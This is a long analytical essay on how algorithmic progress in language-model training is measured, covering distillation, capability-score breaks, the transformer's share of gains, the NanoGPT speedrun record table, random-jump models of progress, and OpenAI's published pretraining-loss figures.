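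Distillation is harder to classify. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can reach a score with very little compute, but only because someone has already trained the larger model. Epoch AI left distilled models out of its main estimate for this reason. The catch-up analysis kept them because it asked how little compute a follower needs to match a leader, and followers do copy. Including them seems right for estimating how quickly a capability will spread, but it is wrong for forecasting the frontier, because the leading company has nobody to copy.

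For the same reason, the catch-up rate is an ambiguous measure of the pace of algorithmic research. If leading companies stopped building larger models, small models would eventually have less to learn from them and catch-up would slow, even if algorithmic research continued as before. Catch-up could also stay fast for a while after frontier research stalled, because followers would still be absorbing the leaders' earlier work.

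### Three figures that agree by coincidence

Several estimates cluster around threefold a year, but they may not confirm one another. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that they measure three different things. The estimates are Ho and colleagues' halving of compute every 8 months, the price study's 3× a year, and a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

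Byrnes thinks the 8-month figure is mostly an artefact of the transformer's scale-dependent advantage. He accepts the price figure but attributes it to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then reach quality levels that used to need a bigger model.

Amodei's figure of 4× a year would compound to about 16,000× over the seven years Amodei had worked on transformers. Byrnes finds this implausible and suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then fall to 40% after buying more chips because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore the 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, but an outsider sees only more compute, used as well as before. Anyone who multiplies the company's gain by its growth in compute counts the same improvement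 twice.

Byrnes himself estimates that the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, has improved less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. That 600-fold saving could break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the hardware and 8× from better data.

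These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. His split between data and algorithms resembles Patel and Han's measurements, which also gave data the larger share. But Cunningham and colleagues' 700-fold cut in the time needed to match GPT-2's loss is much harder to fit into his account, because better data cannot explain so much of a gain in text prediction. Byrnes's explanation of what the three figures measure is more convincing than his estimate of how small the core gains have been.

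If Byrnes is right about the three figures, they would also drop for different reasons. The scale effect would shrink if compute grew more slowly, and price gains would shrink if there were fewer large models to distil. Gains from tuning software to hardware run out as a setup matures, because no chip can exceed its maximum speed, and they start again when a company changes its chips. A drop in one figure would therefore be poor evidence that the other two were about to drop.

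### Searching for a change of pace in capability scores

Researchers have tested capability scores for a change of pace more thoroughly than efficiency estimates. Epoch AI took the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that set a new record, and fitted two connected lines, estimating the date where they meet. The best fit put that date at April 2024, when progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The 90% interval was 1.3× to 3.1× for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. After allowing for the extra flexibility of two lines, the data favoured a bend over a straight line by about 6 to 1, which is decent evidence from 17 points but far from conclusive. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a smaller speedup of about 40%, dated to October 2024.

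The ECI interval ends in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. This early date probably results from requiring the two fitted lines to meet, so it doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, lines that meet could only fit the jump by placing the bend earlier. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data up to September 2026, and found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other, and extending it backwards makes the two cross in about February 2024. A jump in the autumn would therefore produce an apparent bend around the spring.

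In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a broader test with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems. It compared eight descriptions of progress: a constant rate, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one optional bend, and five curves that steepen over time in different ways.

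Epoch AI compared the descriptions by fitting each one to the early data, predicting the following months, then adding the next data point and repeating. It judged them mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, which guards against choosing a curve only because it is flexible enough to fit past noise. It ran this comparison on four versions of the data. One included only record-setting models, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values, and one of these filled in the gaps between releases so that companies that release models more often would not seem to progress faster.

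Progress sped up on all four measures except WeirdML V2. Across the other three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The lines had a jump between them, and the slope was two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test supports a speedup but does not determine its shape.

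A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML V2. Models taking this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent reasoning training has not targeted these conditions. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which are well suited to that training because a computer can check the answers automatically. Progress may therefore have sped up only where developers could train for it. But WeirdML V2 is also the one measure with too little early data to reveal a break reliably.

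This design was much better suited to finding a speedup than a slowdown. The five curves can only steepen and the constant rate cannot change, so only the separate lines and the optional bend could have described slower progress. That suited Epoch AI's question, but its results can't be read as a search for a slowdown that found none. The choice of measure would matter just as much in such a search. Three of the four measures track skills that developers train for directly, so they could keep rising after progress on other skills had slowed, or flatten because the easy gains from reasoning training had run out.

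A change in the pace of capability gains can produce a proportionally larger change in estimated algorithmic progress. If compute grew at a steady 1.5 a year in log terms, the *Rosetta Stone* method would turn the rise from 8 to 15 points a year into a rise in algorithmic progress from about 2× to 13× a year. In log terms, that is nearly a fourfold speedup, although capability sped up less than twofold. The estimate exaggerates the change because the method subtracts a fixed amount for compute. It would exaggerate a slowdown too, since a return to 8 points a year would appear as a fall in algorithmic progress from about 13× to 2× a year.

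Capability scores have one advantage, speed. Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for the score of the next record-setting model. The latest record in its data was 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If no model had beaten that score, it would have dropped below the range after about 14 weeks. If progress had halved, the expected score would have fallen below the range after about six months. Neither signal could distinguish slower algorithmic progress from slower growth in compute, but both would appear years before Ho and colleagues' method could detect a slowdown.

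### Breaks that belong to one company

The industry frontier is the best score from any company, so its trend can change because one company's trend did. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this happened in 2024. OpenAI's progress sped up when it introduced reasoning models, and it overtook its rivals and set the frontier for a while. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, so the two speedups did not combine to make the frontier's slope four times as steep.

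The argument was a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3× to 3×. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused much of the speedup, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

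Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check of the dates. The table gives the slope of a straight line through each company's record-setting models.

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 | September 2024 to April 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 19 |

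The scores support the claim that the companies changed pace at different times. Anthropic's record scores stay within about 2.5 points of a single line from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and they don't bend when OpenAI's scores jump. The sizes of the changes are much less certain than their dates. OpenAI's early slope of 2 is based on four models, and starting from GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 raises it to about 4. Excluding Claude Fable 5 lowers Anthropic's later slope from 19 to 16 and its speedup from about 1.4× to 1.2×. On public data, Anthropic's speedup is smaller than METR's estimate, and about half of the increase depends on that one model.

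The choice of models also affects METR's own chart, which includes models that Anthropic had not released. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with only public models, with only the Opus series, and with only Anthropic's largest model at each date. The last version treats the move from Opus to the larger Mythos series as a jump. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well, so part of the apparent speedup may come from one larger model. These are quick redrawings in a forum comment, but they show that the 1.9× figure depends on few data points.

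The same problem would affect a search for a slowdown at a single company. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July 2026. The standard version of GPT-5.5 had scored 158.7, so OpenAI gained 2.4 points in 11 weeks, or about 11 a year. But OpenAI appears to have stalled if GPT-5.6 Sol is compared with GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive way of running GPT-5.5 that scored 161.7 in April. The 90% interval on each score is several points wide.

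A frontier that combines several companies' models can also hide a slowdown at one of them, because another company starts setting the records when the leader falls behind. If one company holds a long lead, its own slowdown can look like an industry-wide one. Testing each company separately avoids both problems but leaves only a handful of models on either side of a possible break. The date of the break can also depend on the measure used. The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, for example, changes slope in February 2026, almost a year and a half after the trend in its capability scores did.

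## How do a few large innovations affect the trend?

OpenAI's capability trend changed slope when the company adopted one new method, reasoning training. Algorithmic efficiency could behave the same way. If most of the gains come from a few big innovations, measured progress will be fast in years that contain one and slow in between, even if researchers are as productive as ever. How misleading this is depends on how concentrated the gains are, and the studies disagree about that.

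### Many small changes and one big one

In an ablation experiment, researchers change one component of a model and measure how much compute it then needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a small transformer before running their scaling experiments. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Newer activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps inside each layer) and newer ways of encoding word order helped a little. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and the choice of optimizer helped most, but each reduced the compute needed by less than 2×.

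The gains also overlap. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gives 21.7×, but the combined changes gave only 7.9×, about two-thirds of the predicted gain in log terms. Two changes may partly fix the same problem, so the second adds less than it would alone. Measuring progress by multiplying published gains together would therefore overstate its speed by about half. The resulting record could also keep climbing after real progress had slowed, because each new paper's gain would count in full even if it mostly overlapped with earlier ones.

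The picture is much more lopsided at the compute levels of 2023, to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |

They conclude that progress is punctuated, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

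The transformer's 72% share is less sensitive to assumptions than the 3,360× total. Widening or narrowing the gap in exponents by 25% moves the total across a more than 70-fold range, but the transformer's share ranges only from about 64% to 78% if the whole change falls on its part. The choice of which innovations to include affects the share about as much, since adding the paper's rough figures for better datasets and tokenizers would lower it to about 60%.

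### Why another estimate gives the transformer 20%

Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought a gain of 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×). On a log scale, this is about 20% of their total gain of about 20,000×, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

They estimated the transformer's effect from their dataset of published results, which had 103 transformers and 127 other models. They added a constant to their equation that multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer. Fitting the equation gave a value of about 0.954, a 4.6% reduction in loss. They then calculated how much more compute an older design would need to achieve the same reduction. In their equation, each doubling of compute lowers loss by less than 2%, so the older design would need seven times as much.

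Much of the disagreement comes from the constant factor, which leaves the transformer's advantage almost independent of scale, at 6.6× for a run of 10^22 FLOP and 7.2× for one of 10^25. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the advantage grows with compute, and a thousandfold increase would multiply it by about 15. The choice of total matters much less, since a 352× gain would be a 59% share even of Ho and colleagues' larger total.

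The equation also contains a yearly trend, which probably absorbs some of the transformer's benefit. Most of the later models in such a dataset are transformers and none of the earliest are, so it is hard to separate the effect of using a transformer from the effect of being recent. Ho and colleagues mention two more reasons why their figure could be too low. Transformers may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively, and the tests may have been too short to reflect their ability to handle long passages of text.

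The estimates are closer at 2017 compute levels. Gundlach and colleagues' 77× is not far above the top of Ho and colleagues' interval, and Sanderson and colleagues' 20× to 50× mostly falls inside it. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Ho and colleagues for a 60× gain, but that seems to be Hernandez and Brown's 61× result for translation, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example. The 7.2× is probably too low for large runs and the 352× depends on a long extrapolation, but by either estimate the transformer's gain equaled years of ordinary progress.

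### How much came from data

Neither group tested better training data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of gains between 2019 and 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from data (1.51× a year) and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes (1.24× a year). These gains also overlap. Multiplying them gives 44×, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data gave about 15×, or 1.57× a year.

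This need not contradict another of their results, that data and recipes hardly interact. When they trained every recipe on every dataset, adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Test scores and compute savings are different scales, so effects that roughly add in test scores need not roughly multiply in compute savings.

The transformer and better data both matter, and the two studies emphasize different ones because they cover different years. An analysis that starts in 2012 finds one very large innovation, the transformer. Patel and Han start in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they find that most of the gains came from better data.

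Hans Gundlach, who led the ablation study, doubts that better text accounts for so much of the gain. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he notes that the largest GPT-2 model probably saw about 100 billion tokens in training, and that a 2024 replication matched its score on one test with fewer than 30 billion. Some of that reduction came from repeating text less and from balancing model size against data. He estimates that data quality alone contributed a gain of about 2× to 4× over the period. He says the details of GPT-2's training are very uncertain, and he finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised benchmarks.

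Gains from better data may not be smooth either. In Patel and Han's tests, training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on OpenWebText, a simpler dataset from 2019. They attribute this to the test, which asks fairly easy questions about English text, and expect the Pile to do better at larger scales. An analyst who relied on this test when the Pile came out would have seen data progress reverse.

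Data could also cause a real slowdown. Most of the datasets in the experiment are filtered versions of the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed stock of text. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by models can extend the stock, and they say they have no particular reason to expect a stall. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text, and that new model recipes matter more. Many recipe changes keep huge training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that does not show up in small experiments.

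### A dated record of step sizes

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has a dated list of individual improvements, which the studies lack. Contestants compete to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, in the least time. They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same training text, and they stop when the model's loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The contest's record table, copied in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, starts at 45 minutes in May 2024. Over the next eight months, 20 new records cut the time to 2.93 minutes, a 15-fold gain. Five of those records account for 59% of the gain on a log scale.

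| Date | Main change | Minutes before and after | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43× |
| 4 October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26× |
| 14 October 2024 | Several architecture changes | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47× |
| 6 November 2024 | Skip connections and other adjustments | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32× |
| 19 November 2024 | FlexAttention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43× |

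No step reached 1.5×, and most of the largest combined several changes. The size of a step is also a poor guide to how original the idea was. METR (2026), which reviewed the first 77 records, calls Muon a breakthrough, and developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2. FlexAttention gave a bigger step, but the contestant's main change was to adopt a newly released software tool.

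Progress then nearly stopped. A change to the timing rules and a software update raised the listed time of the January 2025 record from 2.93 to 3.01 minutes without any change in the algorithm. By late May, two further records had cut the time by about 1%. The record stayed near three minutes until July and then fell by 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind the fall, with estimated savings of half a second to four seconds each. One commenter on the post had thought the contest was saturated.

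By March 2026 the record was 85.6 seconds, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports a cut to 81.2 seconds that May. Wang (2026) posted the latest figure, 77.34 seconds, in June and credits a group that uses AI to do AI research. Training time halved about every two months during the first eight months of the contest and about every 13 months from then until June 2026, which is a large and obvious slowdown even allowing for the changes in timing.

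The contest's rapid early progress is weak evidence about the supply of new ideas, because the early contestants were mostly catching up. They could add years of published improvements to an old design within weeks, so the dates in the table show when someone tried an idea in the contest, which may be years after its invention. METR estimates that a third of the later records introduced new ideas, compared with only one of the first 20, Muon. It used Claude to help sort the records, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the record table also shows early contestants adopting standard techniques. Gundlach treats the contest's gain as progress since GPT-2 and spreads it over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. This gives about 1.6× a year, whereas annualizing the first eight months of the contest gives about 60×.

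Gundlach's figure counts arithmetic operations. According to METR, Whitfill also found efficiency gains of 1.6× to 1.7× a year by that measure. The 700-fold cut in training time since 2019 is larger partly because it also reflects software that makes the same chips do arithmetic faster.

The pace of records also depends on how hard people are trying. In a later study of the contest, METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. The average improvement per record has stayed steady since January 2025, and as far as METR can tell, the effort per record has too. METR was somewhat surprised, having expected improvements to take more effort over time. If the effort per improvement is stable, a lull like the one in early 2025 could mean that fewer people were working on the problem.

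Smaller improvements are harder to tell from noise. The May 2026 record took 0.6 seconds off the previous time, while an earlier record's code ran about four seconds slower on rented chips than expected from the official times. The contestants had to run the old and new versions ten times each on the same machine to show that the saving was real. METR had a similar problem when it tested AI agents on the contest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran the final algorithms. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the best result will keep some that were only lucky.

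The contest also excludes the largest kind of jump, because a new architecture that helps only in large runs can't set a record when the model's size and data are fixed. So the small steps in the table don't show that progress at the frontier also comes in small steps.

### What random jumps do to a measured trend

A simple model shows how much large innovations could distort the trend. Suppose that small improvements raise efficiency by a steady 1.5× a year, and that 10-fold jumps arrive at random, on average once every four years. The chance of a jump is the same in every month, whatever happened before. Yearly log growth is then

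ln 1.5 + (ln 10)/4 = 0.41 + 0.58 = 0.98

This gives an average doubling time of 8.5 months, close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate in the first version of their study. An analyst who measures efficiency perfectly over four years would see one of these results:

| Jumps in four years | Chance | Yearly log growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.41 | 20.5 months |
| One | 37% | 0.98 | 8.5 months |
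| Two | 18% | 1.56 | 5.3 months |
| Three or more | 8% | 2.13 or more | 3.9 months or less |

Only about a third of analysts would estimate the average rate correctly. Another third or so would estimate less than half the true rate, and about a quarter would find a doubling time of roughly five months or less.

Now suppose the analyst compares two consecutive four-year windows. The second has fewer jumps than the first 35% of the time, so progress appears to slow although the underlying process has not changed. One fewer jump lowers yearly log growth by 0.58, more than half the average rate. Even with precise measurements, the analyst would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

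A longer record narrows the estimate only slowly. Over 12 years, about the length of Ho and colleagues' data, there would be between one and six jumps about nine times in ten, giving an estimated doubling time of 5 to 14 months. This happens to match the interval that Ho and colleagues published, although theirs comes from noisy data and this one assumes perfect measurement.

The distortion depends heavily on the size of the jumps. The next table compares jumps of different sizes, with their average contribution held at 0.58 a year. The last column gives the standard deviation of growth measured over four years, which is its typical distance from the true average of 0.98.

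| Size of each step | Steps per year | Typical error in yearly log growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2× | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 1.5× | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 1.3% (recent speedrun records) | 45 | 0.04 |

If progress at the frontier came in steps like those of the speedrun, the timing of innovations would hardly matter, and a fall in measured progress would need another explanation. If it depends on changes as large as the transformer, their timing matters more than most measurement errors. The first row is probably closer to the truth for 2012 to 2023, given the size of the transformer's gain. It is less clear which row fits later years. The Chinchilla change gave a gain of about 4× at 2023 compute levels, and Patel and Han's figures show large gains from data but not how many separate steps produced them.

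Real jumps are also less sudden than the model assumes. Developers took time to move from LSTMs to transformers, and the advantage grew as training runs got bigger. Suppose a 10-fold gain spreads through the field over two years, while other progress doubles efficiency every 20 months. Efficiency would double about every five months during those two years, then return to doubling every 20 months. A test might correctly detect that slowdown, but the cause would be the end of one innovation's spread rather than a lasting fall in the rate at which innovations arrive.

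### Errors that fade and shocks that last

The jump model differs from the usual picture of a trend in one important way. Ho and colleagues' method assumes a straight line with scatter around it (on a logarithmic scale):

efficiency in year t = starting level + growth × t + error in year t

An error here affects one measurement and has no bearing on the next. If a paper understates the compute behind a model, that model looks too efficient, but the next one falls back towards the line. In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

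efficiency in year t = efficiency in year t − 1 + average growth + shock in year t

A shock here is permanent. After the transformer was introduced in 2017, for example, every later model could start from a higher level of efficiency. The jump model is a random walk with large, infrequent shocks.

Collecting more models from the same years reduces the error caused by scatter around a trend line, but not the error caused by permanent shocks such as large innovations. Even if analysts knew the efficiency in every month of a period, they couldn't tell what would have happened if the large innovations had come at other times. Only more years of data reduce that error. With one measurement a year, doubling the length of the record cuts the error in the estimated growth rate by a factor of 2.8 if deviations from the trend are temporary, but by a factor of only 1.4 if they are permanent.

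The earlier estimate that Ho and colleagues would have needed about 50 times as much data to detect a halving of progress therefore assumes that errors fade. With random jumps, comparing two six-year halves of the record would have a typical error of about 0.67 in yearly log growth even with unlimited data, which is larger than the change of about 0.5 that a halving represents.

Data on other technologies give some support to the random walk model. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled falling costs as a random walk with drift, in which one year's shock can be correlated with the next. They tested the model on historical data for 53 technologies by forecasting from older data and comparing the forecasts with what happened (hindcasting). The model described the spread of forecast errors well across many technologies and time horizons. Because their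 data concern the costs of technologies, applying the model to AI training methods assumes that those methods behave the same way.

In such a model, a forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it extends, because new shocks keep arriving and any error in the estimated growth rate builds up. If 10-fold jumps occur every four years on average and the record covers 12 years, a four-year forecast of efficiency would typically be off by a factor of about 14. Future jumps alone would put it off by a factor of 10.

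Actual efficiency data probably contain both kinds of error. Lasting innovations move the true level, while missing compute figures and differences between tests scatter the measurements around it. Ho and colleagues' bootstrap captures only part of this error, because it redraws the models in the dataset but keeps the history of inventions fixed. Its standard error for yearly log growth was about 0.32 in the first version of the study. Random jumps over 12 years would add an independent error of about 0.33, raising the combined standard error to about 0.46.

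## Did OpenAI's pretraining progress stall before 2026?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, predict unseen text. The figures barely improved for almost three years, then improved quickly from early 2026. An analyst who had seen them at the end of 2025 would have had good reason to report a slowdown, and the later figures make it possible to check whether that report would have been right.

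### Thirteen models and one set of code

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use this measure to inform shared safety standards. He released OpenAI's figures as a first step, acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word as the next token. The overall loss is the average over every token in the test text. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

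OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a small set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed recent model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4, although it came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. Sustained improvement began only with GPT-5.3.

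In work for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

The change of slope is clearer than its exact size. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below that of GPT-3.5, which came out only a few months earlier. Yet the early trend line falls by only about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, because it averages that drop with a long, almost flat stretch. Without GPT-3.5 the early slope would be closer to zero, and dividing by a number near zero can give almost any ratio. The difference between the two slopes, about 0.13 a year, is less sensitive to this problem. METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan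 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The flat stretch also contains fewer independent pretraining efforts than points. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of OpenAI's releases as modifications of one another, built on a few base models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss. Several consecutive points at the same height may therefore provide little more evidence of a stall than one point would.

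### Why loss flattens under steady progress

A loss curve can flatten even when progress is steady, because each doubling of effective compute removes a fixed percentage of the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for modern transformers, so that percentage is 1 − 2^(−0.093), or about 6%.

Suppose a company keeps its physical compute fixed while its algorithms improve threefold a year. Its models start at GPT-4's loss of 0.91, and the lowest possible loss is 0.5. The 0.5 is invented, since the true minimum on OpenAI's code is unknown.

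| Year | Effective compute | Reducible loss | Loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.410 | 0.910 | |
| 1 | 3× | 0.370 | 0.870 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 9× | 0.334 | 0.834 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 27× | 0.302 | 0.802 | 0.032 |

Algorithmic progress is steady here, but the yearly fall in loss shrinks by about a tenth each year. An analyst who used the last column to measure research progress would wrongly report a slowdown.

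But this effect is too weak to explain OpenAI's record. In the example, the yearly drop in loss takes nearly seven years to halve, and the loss still falls by about 0.11 in three years. With a loss floor of 0.7, it would fall by about 0.055. The loss of OpenAI's standard models barely fell over a similar period, so something other than diminishing returns must have kept it high.

If the measurements are sound, a flat loss means flat effective compute, so any gain in algorithmic efficiency must have been offset by a cut in physical compute. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out about 33 months apart. If OpenAI's algorithms improved threefold a year in that time, they became about 20 times as efficient, and GPT-5.2's base model used about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. The loss figures are equally consistent with both models having used the same compute, in which case the algorithms did not improve at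 all by this measure.

GPT-4.5 had reached a clearly lower loss by early 2025 than GPT-5.2 did at the end of that year. OpenAI still knew how to train GPT-4.5, so the most likely reason for the higher loss is that it chose to use less compute to train the later base model. A smaller model is cheaper to run and to put through reasoning training, which was then producing large gains. A plateau in pretraining compute is therefore more plausible than a plateau in algorithmic progress, though this comparison doesn't show how fast algorithms were improving.

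### How much effective compute grew in 2026

The same formula gives a rough size for the improvement in 2026. The yearly log growth of effective compute is

fall in loss per year ÷ (exponent × reducible loss)

The reducible loss is the same just before and just after the break, so it cancels when the two growth rates are compared, and the exponent cancels too. By METR's fit, the log of effective compute therefore began growing about seven times as fast in February 2026, whatever the floor and the exponent are. The amount of growth depends heavily on both. The table gives the rise in effective compute needed to lower loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to the recent model's 0.76. Its last column uses the exponent from DeepMind's 2022 scaling study.

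| Assumed floor | Exponent 0.093 | Exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7× | 3× |
| 0.3 | 21× | 6× |
| 0.5 | 134× | 19× |

GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4's level in December 2025, so OpenAI's effective compute grew by between a few-fold and more than a hundredfold in under a year. A larger training budget could account for all of the growth at the low end of that range, but better algorithms or data must have contributed a great deal at the high end. Even this range is only a guide, because both exponents come from other text and other models.

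### A backlog released at once

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of ordinary research progress together. This is the simplest account of the break, and it involves no speedup in research. The main evidence is a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026. Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

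By gw's estimate, five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining problems, add the stored-up improvements, and then train a few progressively larger models on chips it already had.

Two years of progress at threefold a year is a 9-fold gain in efficiency. Combined with a fivefold increase in physical compute, that would raise effective compute 45-fold, enough for every combination in the table except the most demanding one. An outside analyst would measure no progress for two years and then a large jump, even though OpenAI's researchers had improved their methods at a constant rate. A release schedule can therefore make the measured pace uneven even when progress comes from many small inventions, just as the few large inventions described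 in the last section can.

gw does not claim to have shown any of this, and calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". The evidence consists of a remark by a company executive and what gw calls common knowledge about OpenAI's earlier difficulties. But the account agrees with the clue from GPT-4.5, and it needs no new cause. gw is right that an analysis of the break ought to consider it.

### Faster algorithmic progress

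OpenAI's researchers may instead have begun to improve their methods faster, perhaps because AI was doing more of the work. Mowshowitz sees the loss record as further evidence that progress is accelerating, and quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

The loss record alone is not enough to distinguish such a speedup from a larger training budget. OpenAI's own expectations also give a mild reason to doubt the speedup. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to it. If such a burst had already caused the 2026 fall in loss, one would expect him to say so, though he may have meant a bigger burst.

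If the recent pace came from a backlog, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, unless OpenAI keeps raising its compute quickly. If the speedup in research is lasting, loss should keep falling at something like 0.156 a year. Pachocki has speculated about what models might do at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the recent pace, but in more than three years at the pace before 2026. To tell the two accounts apart, an analyst would also need to know how much compute the new model used, because a large enough compute budget would keep loss falling even after the backlog ran out.

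### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports the concern, doubts it but does not rule it out, partly because the test set is small.

The size of the test set matters less than it seems to, because all 13 models were tested on the same code. An unusually easy or hard sample would shift every score in roughly the same direction and leave the trend almost intact. A change in the relation between the models and the test is more worrying because it can change the shape of the trend.

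One such change is to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that two models of equal ability can have quite different losses if their vocabularies differ. Loss is averaged per token, and a larger vocabulary generally splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. OpenAI increased its vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 200,000 for GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for that.

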